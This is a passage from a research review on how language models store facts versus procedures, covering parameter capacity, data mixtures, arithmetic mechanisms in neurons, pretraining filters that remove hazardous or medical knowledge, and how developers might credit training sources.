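Allen-Zhu and Li trained models with one million to half a billion parameters, and in most experiments showed them each fact 1,000 times. When the training data described enough people, models of every size stored about 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. At 2 bits each, a billion parameters hold 2 billion bits, or 250 megabytes. The year a library opened, if it falls within a known 200-year period, contains 7.6 bits and takes up about four parameters.

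When each fact appeared only 100 times, the models stored about 1 bit per parameter, half of what they stored with ten times as many exposures. At that rate, the same opening year would take up about eight parameters.

Varying the wording of a fact across exposures matters less for storing the fact than for using it. In the main experiments, each detail could appear in any of 50 sentence templates. Models trained on one fixed biography per person, repeated 1,000 times, stored almost as much. But in earlier work, Allen-Zhu and Li found that models trained on such uniform text could hardly use the facts in other tasks, such as answering questions.

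They also trained models without any feed-forward layers. After 1,000 exposures, these models stored as much per parameter as models with feed-forward layers, but after 100 exposures they stored less, by a factor of more than 1.5. Attention layers can therefore store facts if the facts recur often enough, although Kaplan and colleagues found that attention layers alone learned almost no new facts in fine-tuning.

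Real training data contain a lot of text that teaches no useful facts. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part of biographies with seven parts of junk text, and with 100 exposures per fact, the models stored only a twentieth as much about the people as they had without the junk. Even with 1,000 exposures, they stored slightly less than they had with 100 exposures in clean data. Training on the junk may partly erase a fact before it comes up again, or the junk may compete for the same space. Marking the useful text with a special token reduced the loss at 100 exposures from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. The number of exposures a fact needs therefore depends on the rest of the training data.

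### Newer estimates of capacity

In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues estimated a higher figure of about 3.6 bits per parameter, or 450 megabytes for a billion parameters. They trained small GPT-style models on strings of random tokens and measured how much better than chance the models predicted them. The two figures are compatible because a model can reproduce a random string without being able to answer questions about it. The estimate of 2 bits per parameter is more relevant to facts that a model can use.

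For real text, Morris and colleagues separated what a model has memorised about a passage from what any good model could predict. They compared the trained model with a larger reference model that had been trained on much more text. If the reference model gives a passage a probability of 1/1,024 and the trained model gives it 1/4, the passage takes 10 bits to encode with the first and 2 with the second, so the trained model has memorised 8 bits of it. As the amount of training text increased, the models memorised more until they reached their capacity. Beyond that point they memorised less and began to generalise.

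The measure doesn't separate procedures from facts, so this result doesn't show that models prefer procedures, although a limited store favours patterns that help with many passages. Only information that a large reference model lacks can count as memorised. The reference model can predict the height of Everest, so predicting that height counts as generalisation, just like predicting the result of a sum. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, used a simpler test, whether a model repeats training text word for word. They found that larger models do this more often, and that models repeat a text more often when the training data contains more copies of it, with roughly the same increase for each doubling.

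If facts take up a fixed amount of space, better training methods shouldn't let a model of a given size store many more of them. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested this with 1,400 questions, ranging from common knowledge to the research field of little-cited computer scientists. Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of parameters, which explained 91 percent of the variation. The estimated improvement of newer models over older ones of the same size was 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

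Li contrasts this with the "Densing Law", other researchers' estimate that models' capability per parameter doubles about every three and a half months. If that rate applied to Li's questions, accuracy would have risen by 1.29 points a month. Li concludes that improved methods can compress procedures, but not facts, into fewer parameters.

Li's evidence is stronger for facts than for procedures, because Li measured only facts and took the trend for procedures from general benchmarks. Li's choice of questions also favoured a link between model size and factual knowledge. Li dropped any question that a weaker reference model answered correctly and a stronger one got wrong, which removed faulty questions but also real exceptions to the rule that bigger models know more.

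### More parameters or more text

A developer with a fixed amount of computation can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot of text. The computation B needed for training is roughly

$$B \approx 6\,p\,t$$

where p is the number of parameters and t is the number of training tokens. For example, 6 × 10¹⁸ operations are enough to train a model with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens, or one with 200 million parameters on 5 billion.

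In *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) asked whether the best balance between parameters and training text depends on what the model should learn. They trained models with 40 million to eight billion parameters at nine levels of computation, and measured the loss on the right answers to 19 sets of test questions. Some sets tested knowledge, such as trivia, and others tested writing code. At a given level of computation, knowledge benefited from more parameters than the general optimum, and code benefited from more text. They found this difference in the first group of tests and again in a second group that they had held back to check it.

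The capacity results suggest why. Suppose a text contains 10 billion bits of facts. A model with one billion parameters that is trained on each fact 1,000 times can store about 2 billion of those bits. With the same computation, a model with 10 billion parameters can be trained on a tenth as much text, so it gets each fact 100 times. At 1 bit per parameter, it can store all 10 billion bits. But if the training data contains seven parts of junk to one part of useful text, the figures from Allen-Zhu and Li imply that the small model can store about 0.8 billion bits and the large one 0.5 billion, so the larger model loses its advantage. The calculation therefore explains the preference for parameters only if the facts come in fairly clean text.

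The mixture of training data could also explain the difference. In the main experiments, 58 percent of the documents were rich in facts and 20 percent contained code, so code might have needed more training text simply because there was less of it. Roberts and colleagues therefore raised code to more than 80 percent in one mixture and lowered knowledge to 22 percent in another. Increasing the share of either kind of data made the optimal model for that skill larger. At equal shares, knowledge still needed more parameters than code, and the number it needed grew faster. The optimal sizes matched only when the data contained about 2.1 times as much code as knowledge.

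Roberts and colleagues suggest that knowledge is harder to compress than code. Their result is the most direct evidence that facts need more parameters than procedures, but they had only enough compute to vary the mixture at the smallest scale. They also used code as a stand-in for reasoning to avoid defining reasoning. Code is an imperfect stand-in for procedures too, because programmers have to remember the names of functions and what they do.

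Roberts and colleagues' results suggest that frequency also matters within code. Tests covering many programming languages, some rare in the training data, seemed to need larger models than tests in Python alone. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison and couldn't check it properly. If the pattern holds, rare procedures and facts place similar demands on a model.

### What a single mention teaches

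Most facts on the web appear far fewer than 100 times. Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LUMOS*, used the OLMo 2 models, with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, to study even the rarest. Because the training data are public, Ye and colleagues could count how often a name appears in them. They had another language model write multiple-choice questions about passages from the data, each with four options. For comparison, they collected questions about events after the models' release, which can't have been in the training data. These are the accuracies in percent, where guessing would give 25:

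| Questions | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Passages from academic papers in the training data | 75.5 | 83.0 |
| Passages from web pages in the training data | 70.1 | 80.2 |
| Names that appear most often | 86.5 | 92.2 |
| Names that appear once | 53.6 | 68.2 |
| Later news, all questions | 47.5 | 60.5 |
| Later news, only questions the models had failed | 32.9 | 43.8 |

Most of the models' accuracy on facts that appeared once in training may come from good guessing. The 7B model was right about 53.6 percent of the names that appeared once in its training data and 47.5 percent of the news that never appeared there. That gap of about 6 points grows only to 8 in the 32B model. The comparison is rough, because the two sets of questions may differ in difficulty, but it suggests that one exposure adds much less than the 53.6 percent implies.

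Choosing among four options also requires less information than recalling an answer. The choice takes at most 2 bits, while recalling an exact birth date in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment takes 16. A model could therefore learn enough from one mention to recognise an answer but need hundreds more mentions to produce it.

Models can also forget a fact that appeared once in training. Ye and colleagues didn't compare names that appeared early in training with names that appeared late, so their average may include facts that the models learned and then forgot. They also tested fine-tuned versions, and Li cites a study in which models lost isolated facts over successive rounds of fine-tuning.

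Ye and colleagues used the last row of the table in their main analysis. They removed every news question that any of the three models had answered correctly in 11 open-ended attempts, to exclude answers the models could have known from earlier events. They report that accuracy on unseen facts stays below 50 percent even in the largest model. But keeping only questions that the models failed naturally lowers the scores. With all the questions included, the largest model reached 60.5 percent. On RealTime QA, a smaller set of news questions, it reached only 41.8 percent without the filter. Training exposure clearly helps, but how much it helps depends on the questions asked.

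### Facts that a model encodes but doesn't express

Tests of accuracy may underestimate how many facts models learn, because a model might store a fact and still fail to give it as an answer. To find such facts, Ye and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell right answers from wrong ones using the model's internal activations. For names that appear once, the 7B model had a classifier score of 84 and an accuracy of 54 percent. They interpret this gap as a failure to retrieve facts that the model has encoded, and they find that the gap narrows in larger models.

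The two numbers are not directly comparable because the 84 is the average probability, in percent, that the classifier gave to a correct answer when judging it alone, whereas the model had to choose one answer out of four. A second classifier allows a fairer comparison because it also chose among the four options. For names that appear once, it was right 76 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for the model's own answers. In the 32B model the figures were 79 and 68 percent.

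The gap is similar for facts that the models can't have stored. On the full set of later news questions, the second classifier was right 67 percent of the time with the 7B model and 75 percent with the 32B model, compared with 48 and 61 percent for the models' answers. The classifiers may have learned what a plausible answer looks like, or picked up regularities in how the questions were written. Some of the gap for rare names could still come from facts that the model encodes but doesn't express. Estimating how much would require subtracting the gap for unseen facts, which would leave very little.

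### New problems of a familiar kind

Ye and colleagues ran a similar test with mathematics. OLMo 2's training data include the training problems of GSM8K, a set of school word problems, but not its test problems. After reinforcement learning, the 7B model solved 80.2 percent of the training problems and 74.3 percent of the test problems, while the 32B model solved 90.1 percent and 87.6 percent. The 32B model also solved 83.4 percent of GSM-Symbolic, a set of problems of the same form with different names and numbers.

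The gap between seen and unseen is therefore a few points in mathematics and about 20 to 40 points for facts, depending on the news questions. The small gap in mathematics shows that the models aren't simply recalling solutions to particular problems. But the difference between the two gaps is weaker evidence than it seems that models learn procedures more readily than facts, because "unseen" means something different in each test. A new word problem requires methods that the model has practised on thousands of other problems, while a question about later news requires a fact that was missing from the training data. A comparable mathematics test would require a kind of calculation that no training document demonstrates.

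The small gap in mathematics confirms that procedures transfer to new inputs, which by definition distinguishes them from facts, but it doesn't show how many examples the model needed to learn those procedures. In some cases, difficulty mattered more than exposure. The 32B model solved only 72.0 percent of a set of reworked problems from its own training data, well below its score on the unseen test problems.

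### Arithmetic with common and rare numbers

*Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (Razeghi et al., 2022) found that the open model GPT-J-6B was more than 20 percentage points more accurate at multiplying by 24 than by 23, which is less common in its training data. A model that has learned a general method for multiplying should do about equally well with both numbers.

Razeghi and colleagues gave the model two solved examples and asked it to add or multiply a number below 100 and a number up to 50. Accuracy was higher for the most frequent tenth of the first numbers than for the least frequent tenth, by 78 points in multiplication and 17 in addition. Overall, the model got 36 percent of the multiplications and 88 percent of the additions right. When it converted decades into years, which only requires appending a zero, its accuracy was almost perfect and frequency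 hardly mattered.

Even the rare numbers in this test appear millions of times in the training data, far more than the 1,000 exposures that filled Allen-Zhu and Li's models with facts. But these aren't exposures to the calculation itself, because a common number may not appear in many multiplications. The correlation also doesn't prove that frequency is the cause. Small and round numbers are both common and easier to multiply, which could explain some of the difference between numbers in general, but hardly the difference between 23 and 24.

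The pattern suggests that models depend less on particular numbers as they master an operation. The OLMo results also suggest this, since the 32B model lost only about four points when the names and numbers in word problems changed. Razeghi and colleagues' results led them to doubt how far models generalise beyond their training data at all, but that doubt is now out of date. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Anthropic's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. No training document could have contained that proof. Models can reason about new problems, but it remains unclear which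 data taught them the methods and how much of it they needed.

### Many small rules instead of one method

Frequency effects would make sense if models calculate with many small rules, each covering only some numbers. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found rules of this kind in four models, including Llama3-8B. They replaced the activity of individual neurons (units in the feed-forward layers) with the activity from a different sum and checked which replacements changed the answer. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 percent, were enough to produce correct answers for a given operation.

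Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. In the subtraction 226 - 68, one neuron becomes active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it makes every number in that range more likely. Others respond to the size of one of the numbers, to a remainder, or to a pattern of digits. Each neuron contributes a little, and together they make 158 the most likely answer. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 percent of the important neurons to such a pattern. They call this collection a "bag of heuristics" and argue that it is neither a proper algorithm nor a memorised table of results.

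Such rules fall between procedures and facts. The rule for results between 150 and 180 applies to about 26,000 subtractions with numbers below 1,000, so a model can use it on subtractions it has never seen. But the model can learn the rule only from examples with results in that range. A model that calculates this way would need examples from every range and would be less accurate where they are rare. Nikankin and colleagues found such heuristics throughout the training of one model, which makes it less likely that the heuristics are left over from a table the model memorised first.

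A language model has enough storage to memorise the sums of small numbers. There are about 500,000 additions of whole numbers with results below 1,000. At 10 bits per result, a complete table contains 5 million bits and would take up 2.5 million parameters, or 0.03 percent of an eight-billion-parameter model. The 3,200 most important neurons for one operation in Llama3-8B have about 39 million weights between them, although these neurons also do other work. The rules may therefore be no more compact than a table. Their advantage is more likely to be that they need fewer exposures, because to memorise the table the model would have to see each of the 500,000 sums, probably many times. The table becomes impossible to store only for longer numbers. For two ten-digit numbers, it would need about 10²⁰ entries.

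More recent studies suggest that these mechanisms are more general than the phrase "bag of heuristics" implies. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama models the same calculations as equations, word problems and Python code. The most important neurons overlapped across all three forms. When a model solved a calculation in one form but failed in another, copying the shared neurons' activity from the successful attempt corrected more than 97 percent of the failures in addition and subtraction. This shows that the same neurons can produce the answer in either form, but it doesn't explain why the other attempt failed, because the copied activity comes from late layers, where the answer is already present. A model that learned to add from equations could then use some of that learning in code, and exposures in one form would count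 towards the other.

Llama-3.1-8B even uses addition where a different procedure would seem more natural. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked it which month comes six months after August. Months repeat in a cycle of 12, and the model represents them in a circle, but it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February, rather than counting around the circle. Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons in one layer that take part in such sums across all the tasks they tested. Groups of these neurons each track the sum in a repeating cycle, with lengths such as 2, 5 and 10. The cycle of 10 gives the sum's last digit.

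This is closer to a real procedure, because the same few neurons help add both months and plain numbers. They have about 340,000 weights, which at 2 bits each could store some 90,000 opening years. Addition takes more weights than these, since other parts of the model have to bring the numbers together and turn the sum into a month. A procedure can take up as much room as thousands of facts and still be a good use of space, because the model uses it repeatedly.

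### Why arithmetic fails together with recall

Narrow rules could also explain why the weight edit by Merullo and colleagues damaged arithmetic more than closed-book recall. A neuron that responds only to results between 150 and 180 matters for few texts, so an edit that removes the components with the least average importance could easily remove its contribution. Arithmetic might then fail even if the model had not memorised any sums.

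The damage to reasoning was specific to calculation. On a set of difficult exam questions, the edited model kept 67 percent of its original score in mathematics but lost nothing in computer science. In one logic problem, which involved simplifying an expression made of "true", "false", "and", "or" and "not", the edit corrected a mistake. Passages that the model had memorised word for word suffered most, keeping only 3 to 16 percent of the original accuracy. Arithmetic lost less accuracy than those passages but more than factual recall.

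Merullo and colleagues also measured how strongly different tasks activate the components before any edit. Simple two-digit sums, like memorised passages, activated the flat components more strongly than ordinary text did. This is consistent with the damage the edit caused, but it doesn't show whether the model uses a table of sums, a collection of narrow rules, or a precise mechanism that depends on rarely used weights. If the model stores its sums one by one, the edit should damage rare sums more than common ones, as it did with facts. A mechanism like the one Feucht and colleagues describe should fail equally on both.

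## Consequences for choosing data, removing knowledge and crediting sources

Developers have to decide what to include in a training set and what to leave out, and some may have to pay the people who wrote the text. The difference between procedures and facts affects all of these decisions, but researchers have tested its consequences for removing knowledge much more thoroughly than the rest.

### Choosing training data

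Ruis and colleagues suggest that developers could focus on varied, high-quality demonstrations of procedures instead of trying to cover every case. For example, there are about 100 million problems that ask for the slope between two points with whole-number coordinates from 0 to 99. At 100 tokens each, worked answers to all of them would take 10 billion tokens, while a few hundred explanations of the formula would take less than a million. There is no similar shortcut for facts that a model has to recall from memory.

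Demonstrations have to be varied. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained a small model on chess games without checks, then on 3,072 replies to a check by a knight. A knight's check can't be blocked, so all of these replies moved the king or captured the knight. The probability that the model gave to legal moves rose from 57 to 90 percent for new knight checks, but fell from 39 to 35 percent in positions where blocking was the only legal reply. Training on blocks instead raised the probability in those positions to 89 percent. The model had learned the kind of reply it was shown rather than a general way to get out of check. Each result comes from a single run, but they suggest that a training set needs demonstrations of every kind of case, even if it doesn't need every case.

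The best mixture of training data also depends on how people will use the model. Roberts and colleagues found that knowledge tasks benefit from extra parameters, and coding tasks benefit from extra text. A small model that will work with a search engine could therefore be trained on more procedures and fewer obscure facts, but a model that must answer without looking anything up needs those facts.

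Choosing text by topic alone may miss important differences in format. Matlin and colleagues classified pages by topic and format using a scheme called WebOrganizer. Of the 20 kinds of page with the highest influence scores for social reasoning, half were conversational and half were explanatory. Customer support pages about literature scored 16 standard deviations above zero for social reasoning but 7.3 below zero for social science knowledge. Adding more of these pages might therefore improve social reasoning but reduce social science knowledge, though only training on a changed mixture would show whether this trade-off is real.

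### Storing knowledge outside the main weights

A developer who doesn't want to use parameters to store facts can keep the facts outside the model. The placeholder models of Cohen and colleagues are an extreme case because they depend on supplied text for facts about named things.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, instead put specialised knowledge into removable parts of the network. They added small modules to the feed-forward layers, one for each of four domains: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Every batch of virology text updates the virology module, but only about half of these batches also update the shared weights. In a model with 800 million weights, switching a module off removed its domain about as well as training a separate model without that domain's data. According to Anthropic's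 *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a single training run gives 16 combinations of modules, but the company hasn't used the method in its production models.

These modules separate knowledge by domain, not facts from procedures. The Lisp module presumably holds a lot of procedural knowledge, and the virology module probably holds laboratory methods as well as facts about viruses. Roland and colleagues mention a related method by Ghosal and colleagues that confines many individual facts to removable weights. This is closer to a separate store of facts, but Ghosal and colleagues tested it at only one model size.

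The reverse design stores procedures outside the weights. In *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning*, Wu, Sachan and colleagues (2026) used a language model to break up public worked solutions in mathematics, science and coding into 32 million pairs. Each pair has a small question and a description, about 200 tokens long, of how to solve questions like it, without the particular calculations. When a reasoning model starts a new problem, it writes down the basic question, and a search system inserts the procedure for a similar question into its reasoning.

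The table shows accuracy averaged over three models and six benchmarks. In the last two rows, the method generated eight solutions and favoured the shorter ones, which are more often correct.

| Text supplied to the model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 50.0% |
| Pages from a general web collection | 43.7% |
| Google results | 51.1% |
| Openings of similar worked solutions | 44.4% |
| None, favouring shorter solutions | 53.3% |
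| Short procedures, favouring shorter solutions | 58.0% |

The procedures account for 4.7 points of the eight-point gain, and the preference for shorter solutions accounts for the rest. Ordinary documents helped little or did harm, which fits the idea that these problems require methods more than facts. But inserting the openings of worked solutions also lowered accuracy, even though worked solutions are full of procedure. The short, general form of the descriptions may matter as much as their procedural content.

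Wu and colleagues also tested collections of procedures from a single field. Procedures from coding solutions helped more than those from mathematics solutions on all three benchmarks, including competition mathematics. On mathematics and coding, the full mixture helped more than procedures from the matching field alone. These results support using both varied data and code, but they concern text that a model reads while answering, not text that it learns from in pretraining. All three models could already reason well, so the procedures may have prompted them to use methods they had already learned.

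### Why rare facts should be easier to filter out

Suppose that a filter catches 90 percent of the documents on an unwanted subject. If only three documents state a fact, the chance that the filter removes all of them is

$$0.9^3 \approx 0.73$$

If 100,000 documents demonstrate a skill, a filter that catches about 90% of them still leaves 10,000, which is probably enough to learn from. Skills are also harder to filter because the documents that teach them may share no vocabulary, and removing them all could take out a lot of useful text. Common facts, such as the height of Everest, also appear in so many documents that plenty would remain after the same filtering.

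In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering training data to remove knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. Their stronger filter removed any document that contained at least two of 6,178 listed terms, such as the names of viruses and laboratory techniques. It discarded 8 to 9 percent of documents.

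| Test | Unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, each answer scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% |
| Hazardous biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% |
| General exam questions (MMLU) | 44.9% | 43.2% |
| How to do physical tasks (PIQA) | 76.4% | 75.7% |
| Predicting the last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 47.1% | 47.3% |

Guessing would give 25 percent on the first three tests. When the model couldn't compare the options, its accuracy on hazardous biology questions fell to chance. It scored higher when it could compare them, perhaps because it could rule some out. Its general abilities hardly changed.

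The filter didn't stop models from using the information when someone supplied it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about the abstracts of biology papers, and both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well when they could read the abstract. As with the placeholder models, the training data lacked the facts but still contained whatever teaches a model to find an answer in a passage. Anyone who can connect such a model to a search engine can therefore supply the missing facts. O'Brien and colleagues also see an advantage in this, because a company that hosts its own model could give only trusted users access to a database of sensitive material.

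Other filtering experiments had similar results, though the size of the effect varied widely. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic lowered a model's accuracy on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. This removed a third of the model's margin over guessing, without a significant loss on harmless tests. A two-stage filter that added their most accurate document classifier slightly raised the score on the weapons questions, probably because they had tested the classifier on artificial documents. OpenAI has also filtered hazardous biology out of the pretraining data of an open-weight model, according to the model card quoted by Fortune (2025).

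Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens about medicine instead of whole documents. This removes medical remarks from documents about other subjects and keeps the rest of the text. Models can learn from such fragments, as GPT-2 did when it picked up some French from short quotations in English pages. A model with 1.8 billion weights trained on the token-filtered data predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about one 30th. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Medicine includes procedures such as making a diagnosis, so filtering can work on more than isolated facts if the text of a whole field is easy to recognise.

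### How easily removed knowledge comes back

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on scientific knowledge because such knowledge is precise and comes from a small part of the training data. They don't expect it to work on general tendencies, such as writing toxic text. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) makes a similar distinction, but reports that filtering gives lasting protection for whole fields of science and not for narrower scientific topics. If rarity alone determined whether filtering works, narrow topics should be the easiest to remove.

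The text that remains may explain this. In most of their chess experiments, Marosi and Antal left the games intact but stopped the model from learning to predict some of the replies to check. Let f be the fraction of replies that it still learned from, and τ the contribution of all the other training data, relative to what the replies themselves contribute. The odds that the model gives to a legal reply, compared with those of a fully trained model, are then roughly multiplied by

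$$\frac{f + \tau}{1 + \tau}$$

Early in training, τ was about 0.15, so keeping a tenth of the replies would reduce the odds to 22 percent of their normal value. Later, τ fell to about 0.015, and the same filter would reduce them to 11 percent. Removing data therefore lowers the odds more as models improve.

Models trained only on games without a check could still tell good replies to a check from bad ones. When ranking the legal replies to the first check in a new game, they put the move actually played first in 65 to 68 percent of games, compared with 68 to 71 percent for fully trained models. But they had not learned that a player must respond to the check. In the related experiment with intact games, a model that had learned from none of the replies gave 48 percent of its probability to moves that ignored the check.

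A model with this background needs little data to learn the missing skill. Marosi and Antal trained a model with seven billion weights on a corpus with only 3 percent of the usual documents about Rust, a programming language. The model predicted Rust terms with 52 percent accuracy, compared with 76 percent for an unfiltered model. After they restored the Rust documents, the model closed half of that gap with 2.1 percent of the tokens that a new model would have needed to reach the same accuracy.

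Facts followed the same pattern. Marosi and Antal withheld the names of capitals from two other models of that size wherever they came soon after the name of the country. Near the end of training, the models could learn the capitals with 1.8 and 1.1 percent of the tokens that a new model would need. One of them took 12 times as long to learn a scrambled list, with each capital assigned to the wrong country, as to learn the true list, while a new model took only 1.3 times as long. The model must have learned something about which capital goes with which country from the rest of the text.

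Capital cities are mentioned often and are connected to many other facts, unlike the year an obscure library opened. The amount of related text left after filtering may therefore matter more than whether the target is a fact or a skill. A narrow scientific topic belongs to a field with plenty of related text, which would explain why filtering out the topic gives so little protection.

In the best-known result on lasting protection, the filtered biology models of O'Brien and colleagues withstood fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of text about the removed subject. They held up far better than models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after pretraining. But the fine-tuning may have stopped too early to show a recovery. It used text equal to only 0.055 percent of their pretraining data, and the medical models of Rathi and Radford recovered fully with less than 0.2 percent of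 theirs.

Filtering is still much better than removing a skill that a model has already learned. With all the withheld replies restored, chess models that had never learned to answer a check needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to learn the skill as models that had learned it and then lost it. Filtering may also work better when combined with other methods. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered out medical text and also pushed the weights away from medical knowledge at intervals during pretraining. Their billion-weight model needed over 20 times as much medical fine-tuning as a model with filtering alone to catch up with an unfiltered one.

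All of this requires knowing which documents to remove. When Roland and colleagues labelled only half of their data, the filtered models predicted the unwanted domains as well as an ordinary model that had completed 85 percent of its training. Models with removable modules did only as well as one that had completed 60 percent, probably because the modules also absorbed similar unlabelled text. Neither method solves the problem of unwanted skills that are closely tied to useful ones, as attacking computer systems is to defending them.

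### Splitting the credit for an answer

Sindlinger and colleagues list paying rights holders among the uses of training data attribution. Working out these payments is harder for a skill than for a rare fact. Suppose, for example, that each correct answer earns a dollar and the developer divides it among the documents that taught the model that answer. Four documents state when a library opened, and the model needs any one of them to learn the date. Ten thousand documents show how to calculate a slope, and the model needs any thousand of them to learn the method.

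Removing a single document changes neither answer, so a test that removes one document at a time would pay nobody. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, avoids this. It adds the documents in random order and credits the one whose arrival makes the answer correct. Since the documents are interchangeable, each of n documents is equally likely to be the decisive one, and its expected share is

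$$\frac{1}{n}$$

Each library document earns 25 cents, and each slope document earns a hundredth of a cent. A list of the top ten documents would account for the whole dollar in the library case but only a tenth of a cent in the slope case. If one website published 3,000 of the slope documents, it would earn 30 cents, which is worth paying. But retraining the model without that website would make the site appear to have contributed nothing, because the other 7,000 slope documents would remain.

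The Shapley value is also impractical to calculate for real models, because it requires knowing how the model performs after training on every possible subset of the documents. There are 16 subsets for the library and 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ for the slope.

Real documents aren't interchangeable, and the measured contrast is much weaker than in this example. On the average curves that Ruis and colleagues fitted to the 35B model, the top ten documents have about 7 percent of the total influence of the top 500 for reasoning questions and about 6 percent for factual questions. A short list leaves out most of the influence in both cases, but it is more useful for facts because a reader can check whether a listed document states the fact.

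Some of the credit for a skill also belongs to documents that never demonstrate it. The models learned most of what they needed to choose a good reply to a check from the chess games without one, but a search for examples of check would miss those games.

### Scoring documents, groups or directions

Influence scores for single documents work best for auditing a particular statement, such as a false claim about a person. A word search can find the documents that contain the claim, and an influence method can suggest which of them affect the model's answer. Paying sources according to their influence would require more stable scores than current methods provide, because equally reasonable ways of calculating influence can rank documents quite differently.

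Scores for groups of documents are less noisy and fit skills better. An auditor could use them to see what kinds of text an ability depends on, and a developer could use them to decide which collections to license. To work out payments, a developer could group pages by publisher. The study by Matlin and colleagues took about 37,000 GPU hours, so this would be expensive. Before paying anyone, the developer would want to confirm the scores by removing data, since the unlearning test in that study clearly supported only one of the four profiles. Negative scores are also a problem, because the owner of customer support pages about literature would earn money for social reasoning and, by the same logic, owe money for social science.

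Shared directions, such as Rosser's atoms, could help an auditor find out what a fine-tuning set teaches. A developer could also divide payment among examples according to how much of each atom they contain. But this would reward typical examples whether or not the model needed them, so a thousand copies of one grammar exercise would earn a thousand shares. Most of Rosser's atoms also had no clear meaning, and nobody has retrained a model to test this way of dividing payment.

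Payment is simpler for material that a model looks up, because nobody has to estimate an influence score. A search system can record which page it supplied for each answer, and the developer of a store of procedures could link each procedure to the solution it came from. These records show what the model was given but don't prove that the model needed it. People who wrote the training text from which the model learned to read and use the page would still get nothing.
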